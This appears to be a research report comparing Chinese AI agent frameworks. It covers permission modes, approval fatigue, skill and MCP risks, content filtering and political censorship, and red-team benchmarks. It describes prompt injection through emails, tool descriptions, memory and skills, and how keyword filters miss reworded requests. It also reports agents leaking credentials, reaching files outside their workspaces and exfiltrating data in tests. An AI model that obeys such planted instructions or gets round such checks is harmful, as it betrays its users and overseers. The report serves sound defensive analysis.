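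While Auto mode is on, Qwen Code ignores any rule that allows every shell command, because such a rule would make the classifier pointless. Users can also give the classifier hints in plain language, such as "no network calls to this server". These hints are requests to a model, like a system prompt. Qwen Code calls the classifier "best-effort" and tells users to write a deny rule for anything that must never run.

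The classifier receives the full text of a shell command but only the first 80 characters of an edit, and it never receives the web pages or file contents that the agent has read. This keeps secrets away from it, along with any malicious instructions in those pages. It also means the classifier can't check what's in a file that a command is about to use.

Moonshot's Kimi Code has three modes. According to Kimi Code's *Interaction and input*, the default is Always Ask (formerly Manual), which lets the agent read freely but asks about everything else. Ask When Needed (formerly YOLO) approves routine edits and commands. It still asks before the agent opens sensitive files, runs a command that could shut down the machine or delete whole folders, or moves from planning to acting. Never Ask (formerly Auto) approves all of these.

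Kimi Code's commands and settings still use the old names, which are easy to confuse with Qwen Code's. Typing "/yolo" in Kimi Code turns on a mode that still prompts the user about dangerous actions, while Qwen Code's YOLO mode never prompts. "Auto" is the least restrictive mode in Kimi Code but a supervised one in Qwen Code.

Deny rules hold even when Kimi Code runs without supervision. Users can turn off its built-in warnings in the other two modes, but Kimi Code's *Configuration files* says a hard block still stops the file tools from accessing secret files. The help page says Never Ask approves plans automatically, while Kimi Code's *kimi Command* says they wait for review, so anyone relying on that review has reason to test it first.

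Kimi Code also reads permission rules from a project's folder once the user has marked the project as trusted. These rules can suppress permission prompts, including those for sensitive files. A developer who downloads a stranger's project and clicks "trust" may therefore be letting the stranger decide what the agent can do without asking.

The table compares the three programs. All of them enforce their fixed rules in code.

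| Software | Default | Run with nobody present | Most permissive mode skips | Still applies in that mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentScope 2.0.5 | Reads pass, other calls need a rule or a prompt | "Don't ask" (recommended) refuses calls that need a person | Safety warnings and ordinary prompts | Deny rules, ask rules, refusals by a tool |
| Qwen Code 0.17.0 | Asks about file changes and shell commands | Starts in default mode, with Auto or YOLO available | All approvals | No exceptions listed |
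| Kimi Code | Reads pass, other calls need a rule or a prompt | Approves calls that would need a person | All approvals, including for dangerous commands | Deny rules |

The third column shows the biggest difference. When an overnight job reaches a step that needs approval, AgentScope's recommended mode refuses the step and may leave the job unfinished. Kimi Code continues without approval, so the user may not discover a mistake until morning. Refusal is the better default for agents with access to live data, because an unfinished job usually does less harm than a deleted database.

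### Agents that tap the screen

Zhipu's phone agent, *Open-AutoGLM*, doesn't fit this scheme well. It takes a screenshot, sends it to a vision model and gets back an action, such as a tap at given coordinates. It performs the action through the phone's debugging connection, which is meant for developers, and repeats the cycle for up to 100 steps by default. Its guide lists more than 50 supported apps for Android and more than 60 for HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system. The HarmonyOS list includes WeChat, the shopping app Taobao, text messages, contacts and the system settings.

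Phones normally grant permissions app by app, so a shopping app can't read the user's messages. An agent that works through the screen bypasses this separation, because it can open any app where the user is logged in and do whatever the user could do there.

Rules like AgentScope's are of little help with screen taps, because the framework's code receives only the tap's coordinates. The rules therefore can't distinguish a button that likes a photo from one that sends money. Only the model processes the contents of the screen, so the framework has to rely on the model to judge whether an action is sensitive.

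Open-AutoGLM leaves some actions to the user, who completes logins and verification codes by hand, then tells the agent to continue. The framework also has a yes-or-no confirmation for sensitive operations, which developers can replace with their own code. Payment, password and banking pages usually produce a black screenshot, and the agent then asks the user to take over. This last safeguard depends on app makers because it only works on pages they have hidden from screenshots, so it probably doesn't cover a chat in which someone has sent their bank details.

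The guide suggests adding an app's name to the system prompt to keep the agent out of that app altogether. This works only if the model follows the prompt, whereas uninstalling the app or logging out of it would enforce the restriction.

The AutoGLM team describes a safer arrangement for its own service, which runs the agent on a virtual phone in the cloud. People can replay, audit and interrupt each action there, and sensitive data stays separate. The team didn't want the agent acting recklessly on "a user's real phone or personal WeChat", but the setup instructions for the open-source version connect it to the user's own phone. A spare phone with only the necessary apps and accounts would restore much of the lost protection. It wouldn't settle companies' objections to agents operating their apps, which came up in the dispute over ByteDance's Doubao phone.

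### Skills, plugins and MCP tools

A skill usually works with the agent's existing permissions, so a spreadsheet skill can lead an agent that handles email to send email. The framework still checks the resulting tool calls, but its rules generally don't distinguish a call prompted by the skill from one prompted by the user.

Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are different because each comes from a separate program, called an MCP server. 360漏洞研究院 points out that a server running on the user's computer is much like any other program downloaded from the internet. The agent's permission system can block calls to the server's tools, but it doesn't control what the server does on its own, so the user needs a sandbox around the server as well as a rule for the agent. Plugins that bring their own code raise the same problem.

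The rules for MCP tools also tend to be crude. Kimi Code can match an MCP tool only by name, so a user can allow or forbid a mail tool but can't restrict it to company addresses. To protect passwords and private files, Qwen Code's Auto mode normally gives its classifier an MCP tool's name but not its inputs. The classifier blocks most such calls, but if the user adds an allow rule for the tool, its calls skip the classifier. The user therefore has to choose between trusting the tool completely and hardly using it.

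In AgentScope, a custom tool's author declares whether a call is read-only. Version 2.0.5's default mode runs read-only calls without asking for approval, so if a careless or malicious author wrongly labels a call as read-only, it runs without approval.

In 2025, 360漏洞研究院 found that major MCP marketplaces, including mcp.so, didn't review uploads. An attacker could imitate a trusted server's name and put malicious instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads but the user may never see.

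Automated scanning is a limited safeguard because scanners often disagree. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites an analysis by Koc and colleagues in which three scanners checked 67,453 submissions to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill marketplace. Of the skills that any scanner judged malicious, over 80% were flagged by only one scanner and just 0.69% by all three. One reason is that the scanners look for different things: VirusTotal mainly detects known kinds of malware in the files, while SkillSpector analyzes the meaning of the instructions for risks. The figures don't show how many skills are malicious, since a lone verdict may be a false alarm or the only correct one.

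Zheng and colleagues also describe a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues that covers skills made dangerous by their written instructions or by how several parts interact. Scanners that looked only for known signatures, or only at the meaning of the text, missed up to 89% of these skills.

The best-known figure for flawed skills comes from the US company Cisco, which found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 public skills, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026). A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, so most of the developers of those skills may have been careless rather than hostile. Neither the Cisco figure nor the ClawHub analysis covers the Chinese companies' own marketplaces.

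Some Chinese platforms check skills before a company's staff can share them. Tencent Cloud says its agent platform, ADP 4.0, scans a custom skill's code, reviews what data and outside addresses it uses, and accepts only approved software dependencies. The skill then needs approval at several levels. This is the vendor's account of its own product, and the ClawHub results suggest that a code scan will miss a fair number of bad skills. The review of data and network access seems more useful because it limits the damage from any that get through.

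### Do people read what they approve?

An approval step protects the user only if someone reads the requests and refuses the bad ones. The most detailed evidence on whether people do this comes from Claude Code, whose manual prompts work much like the defaults in Qwen Code and Kimi Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless approval, since most requests are presumably harmless.

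Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier behind Claude Code's automatic mode blocked it in 937 cases (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, but missed 6 that testers refused. By subtraction, 110 got past both.

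Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it published the figures to explain why it was making the automatic mode the default. The testers also worked in a prepared environment, and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. Still, the gap is so wide that neither point seems likely to account for all of it.

Habit only partly explains why testers approved dangerous commands. They refused about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so repetition made them worse. But even early on, they approved roughly five out of six. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed that the agent had a good reason for it. Showing fewer prompts would therefore have a limited effect if the prompts stayed the same. A prompt that says "This will permanently delete 200 files outside your project" is easier to judge than a line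 of shell code.

Users also find ways to avoid permission prompts. Nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created their own rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

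No Chinese maker seems to have published comparable figures, but there's little reason to expect their users to be more patient. The problem may be worse for Claw products, which attract people without technical training. Zheng and colleagues argue that such users often don't recognise a risk, don't know what to do about it when they do, and lack the computer skills to change the settings. Users need all three abilities to handle a prompt containing a shell command.

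### Better uses for a person's attention

The most common answer to approval fatigue is to ask only about risky actions. Kimi Code's Ask When Needed mode uses fixed warnings to do this, and Qwen Code's Auto mode uses a classifier. There's some evidence that people take larger questions more seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they're shown, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though they probably reject many of those plans because of their quality, not their safety.

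The 89% figure for Claude Code's classifier doesn't apply to Qwen Code's, even though the two systems have similar rules. Qwen Code uses whichever fast model the user has configured, or the main model if there isn't one, so the quality of its decisions may vary between installations. Apollo Research, a UK safety organisation, attacked Claude Code's classifier with synthetic cases designed to find its weak points, and even after improvements it missed 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

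If the user can undo an action, the agent often doesn't need to ask first. A coding agent can work on a copy of the project, and OpenSandbox's snapshots can restore a sandbox to an earlier state. The developer can then limit approval prompts to actions that are hard to reverse, such as disclosing a password, making a payment or sending an email like Lin's. Holding outgoing mail for a few minutes, though, would give the user a chance to catch the wrong attachment.

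Companies can take many of these decisions away from individual users. Alibaba's coding tool Qoder has an organisation setting that applies only centrally managed permission rules, so developers can't loosen them. Tencent Cloud recommends matching the controls to the risk. Basic permissions and logs may be enough for questions about internal documents, while an agent that writes to business systems should have isolation, approval steps and a way to roll back changes. Chinese policy also sorts agents' decisions into three classes.

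An administrator can consider a rule carefully once instead of judging dozens of approval prompts a day. But a mistake in a central rule affects everyone in the company. Home users have no administrator, so unless they change the settings, the company that chose the defaults decides what the agent may do.

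## How do they control content?

Unlike permissions, which limit what an agent does, content controls act on what it reads and writes. Chinese products use them for both safety filtering and political censorship. Safety filtering blocks things like help with a break-in or the exposure of a password. Political censorship blocks subjects and activities that the Chinese state considers sensitive, from news about a jailed publisher to plans for a petition. Both can produce the same vague error message, so users often can't tell which one blocked them.

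### Four places for a filter

Developers first control content through training. They can teach a model to refuse some requests or answer them in a particular way, and every copy of the weights (the numbers that determine the model's output) then behaves like that. People who host the model themselves can't turn this off with a setting, but they can choose another model or retrain this one. The licences of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 allow modification and redistribution, according to Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), so the main obstacles to retraining are skill and computing power.

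A hosted model interface is an online service that receives a framework's requests and returns the model's answers. Its operator can check both. Alibaba's service seems to check requests. In tests for *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), sensitive prompts to Qwen3 Max returned an error code, which suggests that a filter rejected them before they reached the model.

Moonshot's service seems to check its models' output. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers asked Quinn, an agent running on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, about the 20-year prison sentence of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Quinn searched the web, planned a summary that mentioned the shrinking space for a free press, and began to write. The answer broke off with "An unknown error occurred". A question about research on censorship in DeepSeek's models ended the same way. The model had already started on a frank answer,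 so its training probably didn't stop it.

Installing the framework on one's own computer doesn't remove this filter, because the requests still go to Moonshot. To avoid it, the user also has to run the model's weights or rent access to them from another host. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, far too many for a laptop, so many people who host their own agent presumably still depend on somebody else's interface.

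The agent platform can have its own filter in the website or app where people use a hosted agent. The platform's operator controls this filter, and it doesn't apply to people who run the agent without the platform.

Whoever installs an agent framework can add or delete filters in its code. For example, AgentScope's self-hosted workers allow the installer to add a filter that masks personal data.

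### What a keyword list catches and misses

KimiClaw has a simple filter at the platform level. It connects Moonshot's Kimi website to an OpenClaw agent, which can run in the cloud or on the user's own machine. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao et al., 2026) reports that the website checks each message against a blacklist before passing it to the agent. One blacklisted term is /etc/passwd, the path to a file that lists the user accounts on a Linux machine. If a message contains this term, the user sees "Message sending failed" and OpenClaw never receives the message.

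A list of blocked terms is fast and predictable, and it takes little compute. It stops careless attackers and beginners who paste in a dangerous command from a web page. Because it works before the model reads anything, it blocks a listed term however persuasive the rest of the message is.

But the list only matches words, so a request that describes the file without naming it passes, while an administrator who names it in an innocent question gets an error. The documented filter also checks only what the user types into the website, so it offers little protection against prompt injection. In the budget errand, the hidden instructions arrive in Lin's email, which the agent opens with its mail tool after the user's harmless message has passed the check.

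A classifier model can recognise a reworded request, but it is slower than a list and its mistakes are harder to predict. Companies often combine the two in a moderation service, a separate program that receives text and returns a verdict. The platform or model interface then blocks the text or lets it through.

A refusal differs from an error because the model writes it, often with a reason or an alternative. This matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent can pass a refusal on to the user or try another approach, while an unexplained error ends the task. When a researcher asked Quinn to help debug the error, Quinn started the same answer again and hit the same error.

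### The rules behind hosted services

Companies have a legal reason to filter. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. Offering a model through a programming interface counts as providing a service. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content including incitement to subvert the state, harm to the country's image, terrorism, obscenity and false information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities.

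Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator. Scholars disagree about how demanding this is. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that many firms now only have to register their assessments, with Matt Sheehan, who found that regulators were treating registration more like a licence. Either way, companies have a strong incentive to filter content before launch. The CAC also checks services after launch. In April 2026 it began a national campaign against missing filings, weak security reviews and missing labels, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

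The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654, published as the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the organisations that helped draft it. It requires providers to check users' inputs with keywords, classifiers or other means, and to suspend service to people who repeatedly enter banned material. An appendix describes how to test a service:

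- The keyword list should have at least 10,000 terms, with updates at least once a week. The minimums for individual risks add up to only 2,500, so companies choose most of the terms themselves.
- Classifiers should cover all 31 risks in the standard.
- In a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of the model's answers should be free of those risks.
- The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer.

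The second group of questions has to cover China's political system, history and national heroes, among other subjects, so a model that refused everything about China would fail. It has to answer many of these questions acceptably. This kind of control is harder to build than a blanket ban and harder for users to notice.

The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, not legally binding, though regulators often refer to such standards when judging compliance. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) says it is unclear how far companies will follow these guidelines as they rush to release new models.

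The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. Services covered by the rules must add explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are data inside a file that identify the provider and the content. If an agent lets users export a report that needs an explicit label, the exported file must include it. Zhipu's Qingyan chatbot shows an "AI-generated" notice and adds a disclaimer to copied text, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

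Users can ask for a version without the visible label. The provider may agree if its terms make clear that the user is responsible for labelling. The provider must also keep a log for at least six months.

### Does publishing code count?

China's 2023 measures on generative AI probably don't apply to a company that only publishes an agent framework. They cover services to the public, and a framework such as AgentScope can't generate anything until somebody connects a model to it. The measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a company running an agent only for its own staff appears to be exempt. Frameworks come up only once in the text, in an article that encourages companies to develop them.

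The measures apply less clearly to downloadable models. When the government published a draft, the Future of Privacy Forum asked in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* whether it would cover an open-source model that anyone could install. The final text doesn't mention open source. Chinese legal scholars have since proposed tiers, with a simple filing for basic open models, security assessments for the most advanced, and tight limits on releasing anything that affects national security. These proposals had not become legislation by August 2026, according to Cheung and Wang in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

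Anyone who turns the code into a public service in China becomes a provider. This includes a start-up that installs Coze Studio on a server, connects a model and opens it to the public, even though ByteDance wrote the software. A Hangzhou court applied similar reasoning in a copyright case about an image platform built on an open-source model. According to Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation*, the platform owed a duty of care because it had adapted the model, served end users directly and profited from the results. A more neutral supplier of technology might have owed a lesser duty.

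The labelling rules apply a little more broadly than the others. People who post AI-generated content on a Chinese platform have to declare it, even if they generated it with a self-hosted agent. The rules also forbid anyone from providing tools for maliciously removing labels, which could plausibly apply to published code written for that purpose.

All these rules concern content. China has added separate rules for humanlike companions and a policy on agents, but a hosted agent that writes text for the Chinese public must still meet the general requirements.

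### One filter for politics and safety

The national standard's first group of risks combines political risks, such as subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, with safety risks, such as terrorism, violence and pornography. A provider can use one keyword list and one classifier for the whole group, and the standard's tests don't require separate scores. A high overall score could therefore come mainly from good political filtering.

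The list's 31 entries don't explicitly mention some dangers that matter for agents, such as help with hacking or with making biological weapons, though a company could put both under "other content prohibited by laws". The list also covers only what a model writes, so an agent that deletes the wrong database hasn't produced banned content.

Strict political filtering does not show that a model is safe in other ways. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.2, it found that the model's safeguards allowed agents to get help developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the US models used for comparison. GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, where it appeared potentially stronger than other Chinese open models.

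KimiClaw's block on a system path is an ordinary security measure, and a company anywhere could use the same kind of list. An operator can use a keyword filter to protect a computer or to censor a subject, depending on the terms it puts in the filter.

### KimiClaw and self-hosted OpenClaw

KimiClaw and OpenClaw can be compared fairly cleanly because they share the same agent code. The table shows which controls apply in four setups, based on their documented designs and the behaviour of Moonshot's interface in the Quinn case.

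| Setup | Model's training | Hosted model interface | Platform filter | Framework code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KimiClaw in the cloud | Moonshot's | Moonshot's checks | Kimi website's blacklist | Moonshot manages it |
| User's own OpenClaw, reached through the Kimi website | Depends on the model chosen | Depends on the model's host | Kimi website's blacklist | User can change it |
| User's own OpenClaw, calling Moonshot's interface | Moonshot's | Moonshot's checks | None | User can change it |
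| User's own OpenClaw, running downloaded Kimi weights | Moonshot's | None, unless the user adds one | None | User can change it |

A person who runs OpenClaw at home can still have messages blocked if they pass through Moonshot's website, which checks them against a blacklist. That blacklist wouldn't apply to a message sent to the same agent through another chat app.

Options lower in the table drop political and safety controls together. Someone who leaves KimiClaw to avoid censorship also loses its block on sensitive system paths, and has to replace it with a permission rule or a sandbox that doesn't contain those files. A permission rule is the better tool anyway, because it checks what the agent is about to open, regardless of what the user typed.

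Companies that install models on people's devices are supposed to keep some of these controls. The national standard calls for a local safety module that reviews output with a keyword list, keeps logs and gets updates when the device goes online. The standard applies this duty to service providers, so it doesn't obviously apply to someone who downloads the weights and runs the model themselves.

### How much political filtering survives a download?

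No published study seems to have run downloaded Chinese models inside agents and counted how often political filtering affects the work. The closest evidence comes from chat tests and from the Quinn case, which involved a hosted interface.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed chat test in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about an invented place, a gap that general caution can't explain. US models showed a smaller gap, refusing 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy.

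The Chinese models were also more willing to help express an opinion than to help organise people. They refused 53.7% of requests to organise in support of the government, compared with 41.7% of requests that criticised it without organising anyone. This is a particular problem for agents, which are typically used for tasks such as drafting invitations, keeping lists and coordinating volunteers. Kimi, for example, offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in China and pointed the user to official channels.

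These figures reflect both the models' training and filtering by the hosted service, since Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a platform's content review as refusals. They also tested two small downloadable models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, but reported only their combined refusal rates, which were 36.8% for requests about China and 22.2% for foreign ones. Even if the whole difference came from Qwen, its gap would be about 29 percentage points, less than half the 62 points for the four Chinese models. But Qwen2.5-7B is much older and smaller than those models, so the comparison can't show how much of their gap would disappear if users downloaded the models.

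A model's answers on sensitive topics can change greatly depending on who hosts it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to several models. DeepSeek-R1's answers diverged from those of the mostly Western comparison models in all ten categories, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service showed no such divergence. On US politics, the two versions were almost indistinguishable. This is consistent with some censorship happening outside the weights, though Amazon's version may also have had different instructions or settings.

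Some of the control is clearly inside the models themselves rather than in filters on a company's servers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes an internal feature, meaning a pattern of activity linked to a concept, in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The researchers associated it with alignment to the Chinese government and tested its effect on questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan.

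Retraining may or may not remove this behaviour. Developers often make a new model by distillation, which means training it on another model's answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites work by Naseh and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek-R1's censorship carried over to models distilled from it. But Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it described evidence of "internment-type facilities". Whether the censorship carries over presumably depends on which answers the developers use for training.

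Content control can also slant a model's answers, which is harder to notice than a refusal. In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as US models did, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. An agent can carry such an answer into its next step, for example by writing a briefing from a slanted summary, and the briefing's reader may never see the original answer.

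Censorship also varies with the language of the task. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. In the four Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested, by contrast, the refusal gap between China and foreign countries was about 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English. But 23% of the political answers in Chinese avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. A developer who tests an agent only in English, or counts only refusals, could easily miss what its Chinese-speaking users will encounter.

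## How well do the safeguards hold up in tests?

Researchers test agents in two main ways. In some tests, a hostile user tells the agent to do something harmful, and the researchers record whether it refuses. In others, the user is honest and the harmful instruction, like the extra line in Lin's message, arrives in an email, a web page or a skill. Either way, the main result is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

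The success rate of attacks depends so much on which attacks are chosen that comparing agents is only useful within a single test. In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through four sets of attacks. The success rate was no more than 1% on two existing sets, 40.0% on another, and 64.7% on part of a new set they built.

### Six Claw products and 205 attacks

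In April 2026, Wang and colleagues, from Xidian University and the telecoms company China Unicom, tested OpenClaw and five Chinese products based on it. Their 205 test cases fall into 13 categories that roughly follow an intruder's progress, from gathering information to stealing data or causing damage. Most of the published examples are commands that the agent either runs or refuses, so the tests mainly cover attacks by a hostile user.

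The table adds up the paper's counts for each category. Reconnaissance means gathering information to plan an attack, and discovery means mapping a system from the inside.

| Product | Maker | Model | Successful attacks (of 205) | Reconnaissance and discovery (of 43) | Other categories (of 162) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | Not stated | 33 (16.1%) | 21 (48.8%) | 12 (7.4%) |
| OpenClaw | Open-source project | GPT-5.4 mini | 40 (19.5%) | 26 (60.5%) | 14 (8.6%) |
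| OpenClaw | Open-source project | Kimi K2.5 | 50 (24.4%) | 26 (60.5%) | 24 (14.8%) |
| ArkClaw | ByteDance | Not stated | 61 (29.8%) | 29 (67.4%) | 32 (19.8%) |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 84 (41.0%) | 34 (79.1%) | 50 (30.9%) |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu | GLM-4.6V | 102 (49.8%) | 35 (81.4%) | 67 (41.4%) |
| QClaw | Tencent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 113 (55.1%) | 38 (88.4%) | 75 (46.3%) |

The paper's own summary gives slightly lower totals, such as 29.61% instead of 29.76% for ArkClaw, apparently because it divides by 206.

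Reconnaissance and discovery attacks succeeded more than 65% of the time on average, but many of these successes are harmless in themselves. For example, an agent failed a case if it displayed the computer's network settings or listed the running services, which administrators ask for every day. Wang and colleagues rightly argue that the same information helps an intruder plan the next step, but an agent that refused to provide it would be of little use for maintenance.

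The last column is therefore better evidence of weak safeguards. The products rank in the same order there, but their rates differ more. QClaw's rate is about three times MaxClaw's overall, and six times MaxClaw's in the remaining categories.

The products also have different weak points. QClaw exposed passwords, keys or similar credentials in 12 of 14 cases and sent data out of the system in 12 of 15, while KimiClaw blocked all 15 attempts to send data out. AutoClaw failed 7 of 10 cases involving attempts to gain administrator rights. ArkClaw failed 7 of 12 cases involving attempts to run malicious code, but it blocked every attempt to make it obtain or prepare attack tools. MaxClaw blocked every attack in five categories, including attempts to keep access after a restart.

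Some failures involved missing safeguards rather than a model's bad judgment. OpenClaw printed a private key and an access token in its replies because it had no filter to mask them. Both OpenClaw and ArkClaw could reach files outside their workspaces, an isolation flaw much like the one Moonshot fixed in Kimi Code.

The totals don't rank the products reliably. QClaw ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a US model, so its result reflects that model as well as Tencent's framework. The result may not apply to what most customers use, since QClaw comes with Kimi and lets users switch to DeepSeek, GLM or Qwen. The AutoClaw examples use Windows commands, while the others mostly use Linux commands, so the test cases can't all have been identical. Wang and colleagues also don't report product versions, test dates or repeat runs, which matter because the software changes every few weeks.

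The paper then regroups the categories by stage of an agent's work, but some of the stage figures are misleading, so the category counts are safer to use. The five categories in the tool execution stage contain 47 successful attacks on QClaw out of 84, or 56%, but the paper reports 17 and calls this the only stage where QClaw has effective protection. For AutoClaw, the paper leaves discovery out of the same stage, and including it raises the attack success rate from 24% to 42%.

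### One model in two frameworks

The most informative comparison is between KimiClaw and OpenClaw, both running on the model Kimi K2.5. Lateral movement, the spread of an attack from one computer to others on the network, succeeded in 66.67% of cases with KimiClaw and 8.33% with OpenClaw. Since the model was the same, Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the framework. They suggest that KimiClaw coordinates tools more deeply, continues through more steps and has looser controls while it runs.

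The percentages are less precise than they look because the category has only 12 cases. KimiClaw failed eight and OpenClaw failed one. If the two products were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce such an uneven split about 0.9% of the time (p ≈ 0.009), according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. That would normally count as statistically significant.

But the paper compares 13 categories, and the more categories it compares, the more likely one is to show a large gap by chance. A common correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.004. No category, including lateral movement, meets that threshold.

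Fisher's test also assumes that each product faced a separate set of cases. If they faced the same 12, as the design implies, a paired test is more suitable. Its result depends on whether KimiClaw also failed the one case that OpenClaw failed. The p-value is about 0.016 if it did and about 0.039 if it didn't. Either value further weakens the evidence for this category.

There is much stronger evidence for a difference across all categories. KimiClaw failed 84 of the 205 cases and OpenClaw failed 50. KimiClaw did worse in ten categories, OpenClaw did worse in two, and they tied in one. If the cases are independent, the probability of such a large gap arising by chance is below 0.1%. A paired test puts it below 1% even with the least favourable overlap between their failures. The true uncertainty is larger because many cases resemble each other, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

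Something about KimiClaw's setup therefore probably made the same model more dangerous, despite the keyword list on its website. The cause could be the framework's code, the standing instructions, the default permissions or the tools installed on the machine. An agent with more tools can carry out more tasks, including harmful ones. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how well the products handled ordinary tasks, so some of OpenClaw's apparent safety may come from being unable to carry out certain attacks.

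The choice of model seems to have mattered less in this study than the choice between OpenClaw and KimiClaw. Failures rose from 40 to 50 when Kimi K2.5 replaced GPT-5.4 mini in OpenClaw, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Moving Kimi K2.5 from OpenClaw to KimiClaw added 34 failures.

### How much can a framework protect?

Later tests support the idea that the framework matters, although they cover few Chinese products. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, June 2026) introduced SafeClawArena, a set of 406 tasks. The user is honest in every task, and the attack comes through a skill, the agent's stored memory, a document, or an ordinary request that causes the agent to leak a password. The researchers planted marked credentials in each agent's workspace and checked automatically whether the marks appeared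 anywhere they shouldn't.

Researchers tested three frameworks: OpenClaw 2026.3.12, NVIDIA's NemoClaw 2026.3.11 and SeClaw 0.1.0, a version of OpenClaw with extra security. Each ran with five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The average attack success rate was 53.5% for OpenClaw, 51.7% for NemoClaw and 34.9% for SeClaw. NemoClaw mainly added a separate user account for running the agent's tools, which evidently did little on its own to stop attacks.

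SeClaw's benefit depended heavily on the model. It cut the rate for GPT-5.4 from 69.7% to 21.9%, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed, at 50.2% with OpenClaw and 49.8% with SeClaw. Gemini also became more vulnerable to prompt injection. Niu and colleagues attribute part of this to SeClaw's stricter tool calls, which have fields the model must fill in. Gemini had often hidden credentials when it wrote free text, but it put them into the required fields. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 20% and 22% on all three frameworks.

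Malicious plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, regardless of the model. They run inside the agent's own process, so the model can't block them. They never succeeded on SeClaw, because it doesn't load plugins bundled with skills, though this also removes a feature that some users presumably want.

Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off in October 2026, using 330 cases and seven agents. In 150 cases, an outsider tried to plant a lasting instruction in the agent's settings, memory or skills. Another 150 started with the instruction already there and tested whether it later caused harm. The other 30 were ordinary prompt injections. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three of the agents.

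| Agent | Planting succeeded | Planted instruction caused harm | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 62.0% | 69.3% | 76.0% and 81.3% |
| Claude Code | 26.7% | 21.7% | 56.7% and 50.0% |
| SeClaw | 6.0% | 12.0% | 50.0% and 57.3% |

The last column gives separate figures for the two groups of cases. Both safer agents finished fewer of the tasks the user asked for. A company choosing a default has to weigh this loss, much as Moonshot did when it withdrew some of Kimi Code's stricter checks.

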